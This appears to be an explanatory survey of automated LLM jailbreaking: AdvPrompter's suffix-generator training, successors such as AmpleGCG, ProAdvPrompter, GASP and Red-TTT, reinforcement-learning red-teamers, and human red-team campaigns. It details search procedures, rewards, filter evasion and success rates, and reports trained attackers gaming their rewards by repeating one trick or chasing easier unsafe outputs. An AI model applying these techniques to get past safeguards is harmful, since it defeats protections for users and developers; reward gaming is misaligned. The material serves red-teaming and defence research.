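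$$\theta \leftarrow \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \ell_\theta(q(x, y) \mid x)$$

The improved generator then guides the next round of searches.

These steps come from relaxing AdvPrompter's requirement that each suffix be exactly the one the generator writes. Paulus and colleagues instead penalize suffixes to which the generator assigns low probability, which splits the problem into a search over suffixes and an update of the generator's weights. The penalty also helps in practice, since a suffix close to what the generator already writes is easier for it to imitate.

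The search builds a suffix from left to right, as AutoDAN does. At each step the program randomly samples 48 candidates for the next token from the generator's predictions. It tries each one at the end of the suffix, runs the target model and calculates the loss. The token with the lowest loss may lead to a poor suffix a few words later, so the program keeps four partial suffixes at once, choosing them at random with a preference for low losses. It stops after at most 30 tokens and returns the best suffix.

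AutoDAN checks about 2,048 candidates for each new token, while AdvPrompter checks 48 for each partial suffix. AdvPrompter's search needs only a short list because the list improves during training. Its suffixes were worse than AutoDAN's at first, but were as good or better once the generator had learned which words tend to work.

The program also keeps its best suffixes in a replay buffer that holds 256 of them, giving priority to those that got past the target model's refusal and those with a low loss. Each round of fine-tuning draws on this buffer, so the generator can learn from one rare success many times. That probably helps with the problem that hampered PPO, which was that successes were scarce. The buffer also keeps the training examples varied, so the generator is less likely to rely on a single trick.

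The program went through the 312 training requests ten times in batches of eight, for a total of 3,120 searches in 390 rounds. After each round, it made eight small updates to the generator. These updates changed only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory.

### One round on film endings

Suppose the training list consists of questions about film endings, and the program has reached "Tell me how *The Glass Harbour* ends". The generator starts as an ordinary language model, so it simply continues the sentence with something like "for the first time in years". This does little to the chatbot, which gives the affirmative opening a probability of 3%, for a target loss of 3.5. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out the extra weight that Paulus and colleagues give to the first words of the opening.)

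The search now looks for a better result. The generator's proposals for the word after "for the" include the three below. The fluency weight is 0.1. The table leaves out the cost of "for the", which is the same in every row.

| Next word | Generator's probability | Target loss | Unlikeliness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 20% | 3.4 | 1.6 | 3.56 |
| sake | 10% | 3.3 | 2.3 | 3.53 |
| plot | 5% | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.90 |

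"Plot" has the lowest total, although the generator gave it the lowest probability of the three. A stray symbol might have reduced the target loss to 1.5. But if the generator gives that symbol a probability of one in ten million, it will almost certainly not be among the 48 proposals. Even if it were, its unlikeliness of 16.1 would bring its total to 3.11, which is still higher than the total for "plot".

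A few words later, the search reaches "for the plot summary in our film club's archive". The target loss is 0.7, so the chatbot gives the opening a probability of about 50%. The program puts the suffix in the replay buffer and fine-tunes the generator on it. After "for the", the generator's probability of writing "plot" might rise from 5% to 9%.

The next question is about *Eleven Keys*, an invented heist film. The generator now proposes "plot" more often, so the search chooses from a better list and soon finds "for the plot notes in a lecture on heist films". The work on the first film made this search easier, which never happens when each search starts from scratch.

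After ten passes through the list, the developer can switch off the search. The generator then writes a suffix for a question about a film that was not on the list in a second or two.

### Readable suffixes without human examples or gradients

AdvPrompter finds its own training examples by testing suffixes on the target model, so it doesn't need a collection of human jailbreaks to copy. Zeng and colleagues had trained an earlier generator on persuasive prompts that they compiled partly by hand and that didn't depend on which model was under attack. Many of AdvPrompter's suffixes still look like human tricks, such as saying that the answer is for a lecture.

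The generator starts as the base version of Llama-2-7b, which was trained on a very large amount of human text but not yet trained to chat. Every candidate token comes from the generator's predictions, and the loss penalizes suffixes to which the original model assigns low probability. Human writing therefore influences the suffixes through the language model, not through examples of successful attacks.

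The method also needs less access to the target model than GCG or AutoDAN. To score a candidate, the program gives the target the request, the suffix and the affirmative opening, and reads the probability the target assigns to the opening. Training uses the generator's gradients but not the target's. Grey-box access is therefore enough, and an outsider could train a generator against a model with secret weights if the company running it revealed these probabilities. If the company reveals only text, the attacker has to train against another model and rely on the suffixes transferring to the target.

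Paulus and colleagues give two reasons why the search does not need the target's gradients. Gradients are an unreliable guide to swapping whole tokens, and they are less useful in a search for readable text, which already rules out most tokens. The generator supplies the shortlist of candidate tokens that GCG gets from gradients.

### Results at ten attempts and at one

Paulus and colleagues divided the 520 AdvBench instructions into 312 for training, 104 for validation and 104 for testing. The targets were six open chat models from 2023. The main judge only checked whether a reply contained a stock refusal phrase, and a stricter judge gave lower scores. The table shows attack success rates on the test instructions in per cent, first with ten attempts and then with one.

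| Target model | AdvPrompter | AdvPrompter, warm start | Universal GCG | Universal AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 87.5 / 33.4 | 85.6 / 35.6 | 82.7 / 36.7 | 84.9 / 63.2 |
| Vicuna-13b | 67.5 / 19.5 | 74.7 / 23.1 | 81.2 / 29.4 | 78.4 / 23.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 7.7 / 1.0 | 46.1 / 12.5 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 2.1 / 1.0 |
| Mistral-7b | 96.1 / 54.3 | 95.9 / 58.7 | 99.0 / 46.2 | 86.5 / 51.9 |
| Falcon-7b | 98.1 / 78.8 | 98.3 / 79.1 | 90.2 / 58.5 | 90.3 / 60.8 |
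| Pythia-12b | 100.0 / 80.3 | 100.0 / 84.6 | 100.0 / 96.8 | 100.0 / 96.4 |

With one attempt per request, the ordinary version of AdvPrompter beat both kinds of universal suffix only on Mistral-7b and Falcon-7b. On Vicuna-7b, a single AutoDAN suffix used for every request worked almost twice as often as the suffixes AdvPrompter wrote for each one. In these tests, adapting the suffix to the request often brought no advantage on the first try, even though the main argument against universal suffixes is that they can't adapt.

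AdvPrompter did better with ten attempts. It came first on Vicuna-7b, Llama-2-7b-chat and Falcon-7b, and every method reached 100% on Pythia-12b. GCG was slightly ahead of AdvPrompter on Mistral-7b, and both universal methods were well ahead of it on Vicuna-13b.

Universal suffixes also benefit from more attempts. On Vicuna-7b, trying ten different GCG suffixes instead of one raised the success rate from 36.7% to 82.7%, nearly as large a gain as AdvPrompter's. But each extra universal suffix requires another long search, while a trained generator can write ten suffixes almost as quickly as one. AdvPrompter's advantage in this table therefore depends largely on using that speed to make more attempts.

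AdvPrompter succeeded against Vicuna-7b on 33.4% of requests with one attempt and 87.5% with ten, and the gains levelled off at around that point. If the attempts had been independent, with the same 33.4% chance for every request, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded about 98% of the time. The actual rate was lower because some requests are much harder than others. Paulus and colleagues also tried suffixes from the original Llama-2-7b, before it was trained as a generator, and its success rate rose with more attempts too. Some of the benefit therefore comes from trying varied suffixes, whether or not the generator has learned anything about the target.

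### What the generator loses by predicting

The generator did better on requests it had trained on. Its first suffix for Vicuna-7b worked on 56.7% of the training requests and 33.4% of the test requests. With ten attempts the gap was much smaller, at 93.3% and 87.5%. The generator had learned to write suffixes that worked on new requests, but part of its skill was specific to the training requests.

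GCG did noticeably better still when it searched for a separate suffix for each request, reaching 99.1% on the same training requests.

A developer can combine a trained generator with per-prompt search. Paulus and colleagues also used a trained AdvPrompter, in place of AutoDAN's gradients, to supply the shortlist for AutoDAN's search. The combination succeeded at least as often as the original AutoDAN, in about a tenth of the time. It still runs a search for each request, but the search starts with what the generator has learned from other requests.

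### Llama-2 and the warm start

Llama-2-7b-chat was by far the hardest target. The ordinary AdvPrompter succeeded on about eight of the 104 test requests within ten attempts, and on about one at the first attempt. Paulus and colleagues think the model resists so well because Meta had red-teamed it heavily and trained it on safety examples.

The researchers then gave the generator a warm start before training it against Llama-2. They ran their search against Vicuna-13b, which is easier to jailbreak, to find a suffix for every training request, and fine-tuned the generator on those suffixes. The success rate on Llama-2 rose to 46.1% with ten attempts and 12.5% with one. They suggest handwritten jailbreaks could also serve as a warm start.

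Neither the target nor the test had changed, so much of the earlier failure must have come from the training. An untrained generator attacking Llama-2 probably finds almost no successful prompts to learn from, while one already trained on Vicuna-13b starts with some useful patterns. The warm start made little difference on the easier models, where many prompts succeeded from the beginning.

A success rate even higher than 46.1% is probably possible, since PRS, which searches by random token swaps, reached 82% on the same model, though with different requests and a different judge.

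### How readable the suffixes were

AdvPrompter's suffixes had a perplexity of 12.0 on Vicuna-7b and 7.1 on Pythia-12b. Their perplexity rose to 86.8 against Llama-2-7b-chat, and to 158.8 with the warm start. AutoDAN's perplexities also rose against this model. Both methods seem to need less natural wording to break a hard target.

These scores somewhat favour AdvPrompter because the generator started as Llama-2-7b, training penalized it for writing text that Llama-2-7b rates as improbable, and the perplexities were also calculated with Llama-2-7b. A filter that used a different language model might give the suffixes higher perplexities. But this bias is far too small to explain the gap between AdvPrompter and GCG, whose perplexities were around 100,000.

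The suffixes have low perplexity, but a person might well find them odd because they stop at 30 tokens, often in the middle of a sentence. They would still pass a filter that only detects random strings.

### Transfer to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter on Vicuna-13b to attack models that return only text, then sent its suffixes to the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March and June 2023. They compared it with universal suffixes from GCG and AutoDAN, also optimized on Vicuna-13b. Even with one attempt, AdvPrompter succeeded more often than either method on both OpenAI models, and its lead grew considerably with ten attempts.

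This result is better than the scores on Vicuna-13b would suggest. AdvPrompter did worse than both universal methods on that model, with one attempt or ten, yet its suffixes worked better on other models. The universal suffixes may have been fitted more closely to the quirks of Vicuna-13b. Readability can't be the whole explanation, since AutoDAN's suffixes are readable too. Paulus and colleagues credit the variety of AdvPrompter's suffixes and their fit to each request, which is plausible, though the experiment didn't separate these two causes.

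The tests covered some simple defences, such as standing instructions that tell the chatbot to be safe, but not a second model that checks the chatbot's inputs and outputs. A suffix that gets a chatbot to describe the end of *The Glass Harbour* may be useless if such a model blocks the answer.

### A fixed opening as the goal

AdvPrompter optimizes for the same affirmative opening as GCG, so its generator may learn to produce suffixes that make the target model agree at first and then give a useless reply. AdvPrefix was designed to fix this weakness in the shared objective.

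Amos acknowledges that a fixed opening "can only go so far" and suggests either searching for better openings, as AdvPrefix does, or having a language model judge the replies. With a language model as judge, however, the attacker can no longer calculate gradients through the whole process.

AdvPrompter doesn't use the target's gradients, so losing them would matter less than the extra computation. A full search with four partial suffixes, 48 candidates for each and 30 tokens requires about 5,600 scores. With a fixed opening, the target can produce each score without writing a reply. A judge would need to read a complete reply for every score, unless the developer used it only on finished suffixes.

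### From "state-of-the-art" to "highly competitive"

In the April 2024 abstract, Paulus and colleagues claimed "state-of-the-art results" on AdvBench and said that AdvPrompter wrote prompts about 800 times faster than existing optimization methods. They made more modest claims in the abstract published in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, calling the results "highly competitive" and saying that AdvPrompter wrote prompts "in seconds", without saying how many times faster this was.

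The newer wording fits the 2024 results better. AdvPrompter scored best on three of the six open models when allowed ten attempts, but with one attempt it scored below a universal suffix on several of them. The 800-fold figure is the ratio between the time a search takes to find a suffix and the time a trained generator takes to write one, excluding the generator's training time.

The ICML abstract also extends the claim to HarmBench, a more varied set of requests from Mazeika and colleagues. A second benchmark matters more for a generator than for a per-prompt search, because only the generator depends on training examples. In 2024, AdvPrompter's training and test requests both came from AdvBench, where many requests resemble one another, so the results were weaker evidence that it works on unfamiliar requests than a test on a different list would be.

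*SALSA* (2026), a more recent trained suffix generator, uses AdvBench to test requests close to the training data and MaliciousInstruct to test different kinds of misuse. In its tests with the HarmBench judge, the generator writes 100 suffixes for each request, and the attack counts as successful if any of them works. That is ten times as many attempts as in AdvPrompter's main results. A high score on this measure would show that the generator can produce a working suffix within 100 attempts, but not that it usually writes one.

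## Later generators: better training, more variety, and learning during the attack

Researchers had trained language models to attack other models before AdvPrompter. Two years earlier, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. They used Gopher itself to write questions meant to draw offensive replies, but these were ordinary questions rather than jailbreaks.

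An untrained copy of Gopher wrote half a million questions, and a classifier labeled 3.7% of the chatbot's replies offensive. The researchers then trained the generator with reinforcement learning, giving it a higher reward the more likely the classifier rated the chatbot's answer to be offensive. After training, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", in variations on "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

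The reward depended only on how offensive the replies were, so the generator was not penalized for repeating versions of its best question, even though a developer learns little from them. Later trained attackers have had the same problem, and much of the research since 2022 has been aimed at correcting it.

Perez and colleagues penalized the generator for drifting too far from its original word probabilities. With a stronger penalty, its questions drew fewer offensive replies but became about as varied and as difficult as those written by paid human testers. The researchers measured variety with Self-BLEU, which counts the short runs of words each question shares with the others. It doesn't detect paraphrases, so two questions about invisibility could be rated quite different if they used different words.

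### Fast but unreadable

In April 2024, the same month AdvPrompter appeared, *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) described a generator that writes 200 suffixes in about four seconds. The generator is fast, but its suffixes are all gibberish because it was trained on suffixes from GCG, which are gibberish too.

GCG keeps only the suffix with the lowest loss, but that suffix can still have a high loss on the first token of the reply, which leaves the model likely to refuse. Liao and Sun therefore tested every candidate from the search. On 30 requests to Llama-2-7b-chat, this raised the success rate from 20% to 77%, with an average of about 12,000 working suffixes for each request that succeeded.

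These leftovers became the training data. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), a follow-up paper, reports 200 working suffixes for each training request. When the trained generator wrote 200 suffixes for each of 100 new requests, at least one suffix worked on Llama-2-7b-chat for 99% of the requests. On average only 11 of the 200 worked, so the high success rate depended on making many attempts.

Liao and Sun measured variety by edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one suffix into another. Edit distance is a poor measure of variety for gibberish suffixes, because two random strings are far apart even if they affect the model in the same way.

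Perplexity filters still catch these suffixes. In *ProAdvPrompter* (2025), Di, He and colleagues tested AmpleGCG on 27 HarmBench requests, and a filter cut its success rate from 96% to zero. Liao and Sun had evaded such filters by repeating the request several times so that ordinary words diluted the nonsense. Di and colleagues found that this failed against a filter that checks short stretches of text separately.

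### Three successors to AdvPrompter

AdvPrompter runs a compute-intensive, token-by-token search in every round of training. ProAdvPrompter uses that search only in an opening "exploration" stage. The generator trains on the best suffix found for each request, even if it failed, because a suffix that nearly works can still lead to one that does.

In the "exploitation" stage that follows, the generator writes complete suffixes by itself, and the program keeps only those that succeed. It also drops requests that already have many successes, to give harder ones more weight. Each round uses only about 100 examples. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the first round raised success on the training requests from 53% to 83% with ten attempts, as measured with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe.

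Di and colleagues report main results, also with ten attempts, of 99.68% for Llama-2-7b-chat and 97.12% for Llama-3-8B. Both figures are for the training requests and come from a judge that only checks for refusal phrases. On new requests, the score was 99.04% for each model. The gain was larger with a single attempt, where ProAdvPrompter succeeded on 82% and 86% of new requests, compared with 12.5% on both models for AdvPrompter with a warm start.

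Part of ProAdvPrompter's success comes from a long handwritten template that it wraps around every request. It borrowed the template from an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues that searches by random token swaps. The template was meant partly to fix a problem with AdvPrompter, which sometimes added words that made the request harmless. Alone, the template succeeded only about 1% of the time on these two models, so the trained suffixes were essential. But ProAdvPrompter already did much better than AdvPrompter during the exploration stage, when both used the same search and the template was the main difference. Unlike AdvPrompter, ProAdvPrompter relies on a human-written jailbreak, but its success rate is much higher.

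ADV-LLM, introduced by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities*, also starts with handwritten text. The researchers wrote the beginning of the suffix and chose an affirmative opening that matched each target's usual style, much as AdvPrefix does. The generator then repeatedly writes suffixes and trains on every success so far. Its sampling is very random at first and becomes less so, which lets it try many ideas early and concentrate on the promising ones later.

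The strictest of the several judges Sun and colleagues used was GPT-4, which counted an attack as successful only if the reply was detailed and useful. By that standard, one suffix per request succeeded 54% of the time on Llama-2-7b-chat and 69% on Llama-3-8B, and trying 50 suffixes raised these rates to 94% and 98%. But these tests used the same 520 AdvBench requests as the training. On 100 requests from a different list, one suffix succeeded only 10% and 24% of the time. Fifty suffixes still reached 98% on Llama-3-8B, but only 60% on Llama-2. Much of the generator's first-try success therefore depended on having seen the requests in training.

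ProAdvPrompter and ADV-LLM both need the target's output probabilities for training. *GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) removes that requirement, so an outsider can train the generator using only the target's text replies.

Without the target's probabilities, the program has to send each suffix to the target and have another model score the reply. To run fewer of these tests, GASP uses Bayesian optimization, a method for choosing which experiment to run next. The generator writes a pool of suffixes and represents each as a point in a space where similar suffixes lie close together. A statistical model then predicts the score of every untested suffix and how uncertain the prediction is. If "for our film club's archive" scores well, "for our cinema society's records" probably will too. A suffix unlike any tested so far is also worth trying because its score is hard to predict. After the tests,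 the program trains the generator to prefer the suffixes that scored best.

Basani and Zhang tested GASP on 100 requests unlike those in its training data. Scored by StrongREJECT, a judge from other researchers, it succeeded on 31% to 34% of them with ten attempts against three Llama models, compared with 4% to 13% for AdvPrompter. With one attempt, it succeeded on 7% to 15%. GASP's own judge put the ten-attempt rate at 64% to 71%, but the generator was trained to score well with that judge, so the lower figures are more trustworthy. On HarmBench requests to Llama-2, GASP did no better than AdvPrompter. Its clearest advantage is that it can train against a model that returns only text.

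### The return of reinforcement learning

These three generators learn mainly by copying suffixes that worked. With reinforcement learning, a judge can score the whole reply, so the attacker doesn't have to aim for a fixed opening to the reply. AdvPrompter's inventors had tried reinforcement learning with PPO but made no progress on their full training set. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used it successfully in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, and also tried to stop the attacker from repeating itself.

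One method separates choosing goals from achieving them. A language model first produces a long, varied list of goals by inventing them or adapting old attempts by human testers. This is easy because the goals only have to be varied. Each goal comes with an example attack, which usually fails, and a question for the judge, such as "Does this text reveal how *The Glass Harbour* ends?" The attacker reads the goal and the example, and learns to write a prompt that works.

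It then makes several more attempts at the same goal. Each time it can see its earlier prompts and whether they succeeded, and it earns less if the new prompt resembles an old one. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{variety}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

The example term applies only to the first attempt. It rewards prompts that stay close to the example, so that attacks on different goals remain different. The variety term applies to the later attempts. The length term discourages padding, which is an easy way to make a prompt look new.

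Because the terms are multiplied, the attacker can't get a high reward while neglecting any of them. Suppose one prompt scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for variety, while another scores 0.6 for both, and the other terms are 1. The products are 0.09 and 0.36, so the second prompt gets four times the reward. If the program averaged the two scores instead, the prompts would get 0.5 and 0.6, and training would push the attacker only weakly toward more varied prompts.

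### How to measure variety

Beutel and colleagues measured variety with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. If $\phi(p)$ is the embedding of prompt $p$, the variety score of the latest prompt $p_T$ is

$$1 - \max_{t<T} \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(p_t), \phi(p_T)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity between two embeddings. The score depends on whichever earlier prompt is most similar, so the attacker can't do well by alternating between two tricks.

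This measure has a weakness. "For the plot notes in a lecture on heist films" and "for the plot notes in a lecture on romances" concern different films, so their embeddings differ, but the trick is the same. Beutel and colleagues therefore worked out which directions in the embeddings reflect the goals and removed them:

$$\phi_{\text{style}}(p) = \phi(p) - \phi(p)P$$

Here $P$ is a matrix that projects an embedding onto the goal directions. The rest of the embedding should mostly reflect the tactic, and the two lecture prompts would now look almost identical.

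The main jailbreak experiment used models about the size of GPT-3.5 to attack GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives averages over ten attempts for each goal.

| Attacker | Variety | Variety of style | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with an example attack | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Reward for differing from earlier batches | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Varied goals, one attempt in training | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
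| Varied goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Varied goals, several attempts, style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Plain reinforcement learning produced nearly the same prompt every time, as it had for Perez and colleagues. The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower, but its prompts were almost ten times as varied in style.

The attackers mostly ignored their assigned goals, though. Half of the success reward came from the question about the goal and half from a general detector of unsafe text. The success rates in the table also come from that detector. The attackers learned to satisfy it by eliciting unsafe text that was easier to get than what they had been assigned. Measured by the goal questions, the attackers trained with several attempts reached the assigned goal only 3% of the time, and the one-attempt version reached it 15% of the time.

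The separation worked better for prompt injection, where the goal question was the only measure of success. The full method succeeded 35% of the time there, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker.

Measures of variety can also mislead. The attacker with a reward for differing from earlier batches scored four times as high on variety as plain reinforcement learning, but its prompts still looked fairly uniform when the researchers read them. Its success rate also varied greatly between training runs. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards for differing from past attacks encourage variety at first, but become less effective as training continues.

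### Trading success against variety

In January 2026, a team from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University proposed dropping fixed lists of requests. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, give the attacker a written policy, such as a ban on helping with fraud, and let it look for any way to make the target break it. They used 14 policies, and scored attackers on more than their success rate:

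- Coverage is the share of policies for which more than a tenth of the attacker's prompts succeed, leaving out near-copies.
- Diversity is the average number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts for a policy.
- Fidelity measures how closely the prompts resemble those of real users, using the perplexity of a small model trained on real conversations.

Before training, the attacker, Google's Gemma 3 27B, writes thousands of prompts. The program sends each one to the target, Llama-3.1-8B, five times, and counts it as a success only if all five replies are unsafe. It then trains the attacker on pairs of prompts, so that the attacker becomes more likely to write the better one in each pair. The choice of pairs determines what the attacker improves at. Removing near-duplicates increases diversity, and adding pairs in which the preferred prompt sounds more like a real user increases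 fidelity.

| Training data | Coverage | Success | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Successes against failures | 92.9% | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| The same, with near-duplicates removed | 85.9% | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Successes against failures, plus fidelity pairs | 85.9% | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Near-duplicates removed, plus fidelity pairs | 85.9% | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

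Training only for success more than doubled the success rate and slightly reduced the number of topics. The last version beat the untrained attacker on every measure, but had the lowest success rate of the trained ones. The paper calls this result Pareto optimal, meaning no measure could improve without another getting worse. The experiments show a good compromise but can't rule out a better one.

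A developer can choose a version that favors coverage to find out which policies a model will break, or one that favors diversity to collect examples for safety training.

The team also retrained the target to refuse the attacks they had found, then retrained the attacker against the safer target. After two rounds, the retrained attacker's success rate fell from 48% to 39%, and the untrained attacker's fell from 21% to 14%. They didn't test the original trained attacker on the safer targets, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a generator becomes less effective without retraining.

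### Goals the attacker has never seen

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to train an attacker that could take any goal described in plain language, including goals it hadn't been trained on.

A large model turns each goal into specific examples, suggests ways to disguise the request, and lists criteria for success. The attacker, the much smaller Qwen3-8B, reads an example and a suggested disguise and writes a prompt. A judge applies the criteria to the target's reply. The reward is lowest for output that contains no usable prompt, higher for a prompt that fails, and highest for one that works. Developers don't need to build a detector for each goal before training.

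On goals from the training set, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for Qwen3-8B before training. On new goals, including some related to software security, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the untrained model. Another version of the attacker, trained against a different target, reached 38% on the new goals. The drop from 85% is partly due to a change of judge, since a language model judged the familiar goals and fixed detection programs judged the new ones. It is fairer to compare the attacker with the untrained model on the same new goals, where the gain was modest. On some of these goals both models scored zero, because the large model had changed the goal so much while writing the examples that the detector checked for something else.

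More training helped with familiar goals, but success on some new ones peaked early. This resembles Jailbreak-Zero, where training on too many examples for each policy made the attacker worse at policies it hadn't seen.

Reinforcement learning didn't increase variety here either. The untrained model's successful prompts were slightly more varied on average than those of the best trained attackers. Rewarding variety sometimes improved both variety and success on new goals, but it also made training unstable, and some runs collapsed.

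### Learning during the attack

All these generators keep the same weights once training ends, even those that can react to a refusal. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) argued that such frozen attackers depend almost entirely on how many prompts they can try. If an attacker rarely writes the kind of prompt that would work on a difficult request, more attempts will mostly produce the same failures.

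Many attempts can make even an untrained attacker effective. Jailbreak-Zero's untrained attacker wrote 1,000 prompts for each HarmBench request, and the program picked the 30 that worked best on smaller open models. At least one of the 30 succeeded on GPT-4o for 99.5% of the requests. But not every tester can make so many attempts, and some targets are harder to jailbreak.

Red-TTT trains the attacker during the attack. It divides a budget of 120 prompts into rounds. After each round, a judge scores the target's replies, giving partial credit for partial answers, and the program updates a small set of added weights before the attacker writes the next batch. After each request, it deletes the added weights and returns to the original attacker for the next one. It needs only text replies from the target, but the tester must be able to change the attacker's weights.

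The update is unusual because one success is enough. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages every prompt that beats the average, but a tester who needs a single working prompt doesn't care about the average. Red-TTT gives prompt $i$, with score $r_i$, the weight

$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}} - \frac{1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts in the update. Prompts with a positive weight become more likely, and those with a negative weight less likely. A larger $\beta$ concentrates the encouragement on the best prompts, and the program raises it from round to round.

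Suppose four prompts meant to get the ending of *The Glass Harbour* score 0, 0, 2 and 3. The average is 1.25, so ordinary training would make the last two more likely. With $\beta = 1$, Red-TTT gives the best prompt a weight of 0.43, the second-best almost zero, and each failure −0.22. Red-TTT also saves the best prompts from earlier rounds and reuses them in later updates, much like AdvPrompter's replay buffer.

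Hu, Li and colleagues tested three attackers, all using models of the same size, on HarmBench requests to Llama-3-8B, gpt-oss-20b, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One was untrained, one followed a published procedure for rewriting requests, and one, Jailbreak-R1, had learned to jailbreak through reinforcement learning. The table shows each attacker's average success rate across the four targets.

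| Attacker | One prompt | 120 prompts, frozen | 120 prompts, Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.5% | 38.1% | 57.3% |
| Rewriting procedure | 10.0% | 68.3% | 80.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 10.1% | 61.4% | 79.0% |

Red-TTT raised the overall success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%, and it helped in all 12 combinations of attacker and target. It also succeeded on 23% to 69% of the requests that the frozen attacker had failed on after 120 attempts. The judge's scores during the attack came partly from the same classifier that decided the final results, which could have inflated those results. But when a separate model judged the untrained attacker's results, Red-TTT still did better.

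When the untrained attacker targeted Llama-3-8B, the frozen version needed about 17 times as many prompts to match Red-TTT. The researchers don't claim that this figure holds elsewhere. Red-TTT also seems sensitive to changes in its design. With the same attacker and target, it scored 66% and the frozen attacker 49%, but changing a single part of Red-TTT, such as removing the saved prompts, usually lowered its score to between 46% and 50%.

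### A frozen generator or a new effort for each request

Red-TTT partly returns to per-prompt search. Like GCG, it optimizes separately for each request, but it adjusts the attacker's weights instead of a string of tokens. Both methods discard most of what they learn before starting the next request, which was Amos's complaint about search. Hu, Li and colleagues reset the weights deliberately, so that each result would reflect only what the attacker learned during that attack, and they suggest carrying the learning over as a next step.

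The comparison with frozen attackers also counts only prompts. Both sides used 120, but Red-TTT did extra computing to update its weights. Counting only prompts is fair for someone testing a commercial chatbot, where the number of queries is often the main limit. A developer testing its own model can send as many prompts as its computers allow, and might do better with more attempts from a frozen attacker.

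Training in advance still helped. Jailbreak-R1 with frozen weights succeeded 61.4% of the time on average, compared with 57.3% for the untrained attacker with Red-TTT. Adding Red-TTT to Jailbreak-R1 raised its success rate to 79.0%. Training in advance and learning during the attack seem to add to each other, as they did when Paulus and colleagues used a trained AdvPrompter to guide AutoDAN's search.

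A frozen generator suits a developer who wants thousands of varied prompts, because learning afresh for each one would be slow and many requests don't need it. Red-TTT is most useful for the requests on which the frozen generator fails. In Hu, Li and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on many requests that a frozen generator had failed 120 times, with the share ranging from 23% to more than two-thirds. So if a frozen generator has failed 120 times to get the ending of *The Glass Harbour*, the developer can't safely conclude that the chatbot guards it well.

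## The case for human red-teamers

Search algorithms and generators need people to write the list of requests or the policy to attack, and to choose the judge that scores the replies. Human red-teamers can start without any of these, and they sometimes find problems that nobody had thought to list.

### How a company organizes a campaign

OpenAI has used outside testers since 2022, when it was preparing DALL-E 2. Its campaigns start with threat modelling, in which staff work out who might misuse the system, how they might do it, and who would be harmed. Staff set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results, and the outside testers then refine or widen those priorities.

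These priorities determine whom OpenAI recruits. Ahmad and colleagues report that for GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, misleading and biased pictures mattered more. The testers may be academics, specialists in a field or firms that sell red-teaming.

The company also has to choose which version to test. An early version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but it is harder to use, and the findings may be out of date by release. With a nearly finished version, testers can attack the safeguards. Testing after release covers the whole product, including the company's monitoring of users, but the public already has access by then.

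Some testers get open-ended instructions, while others get fixed topics and a set format for their reports. A typical report contains the prompt, the model's reply, a category, a severity rating and the reason for that rating.

Staff then check the findings against the company's policies. For example, a tester might find that the film chatbot refuses to describe endings but will recite a film's last line. If the spoiler policy doesn't mention last lines, someone has to decide whether this is a fault before any judge can score it. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes this review as a normal step after a campaign, and it can lead to a new policy or a change in how the model should behave.

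Human red-teamers' findings can also become automatic tests. OpenAI expanded the DALL-E 3 testers' prompts into a larger set, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or rewrote the prompts that broke its policy.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier, much looser project at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The project recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations and could finish at least ten an hour.

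Anthropic asked testers to make the AI "behave badly" and suggested a few topics, but didn't define harm. At each turn the model gave two replies, so testers had twice as many chances to see a bad one. They picked the more harmful reply, and Anthropic used these choices to train a model that scores how harmless a reply is.

Crowd workers wrote 38,961 attacks, but about 50 people wrote roughly 80% of them. Some workers reused a template, asking for an insulting word for one group after another. Mechanical Turk paid them by the task, so repetition raised their earnings. Perez and colleagues' generator produced thousands of questions about being invisible for much the same reason, because repetition raised its reward.

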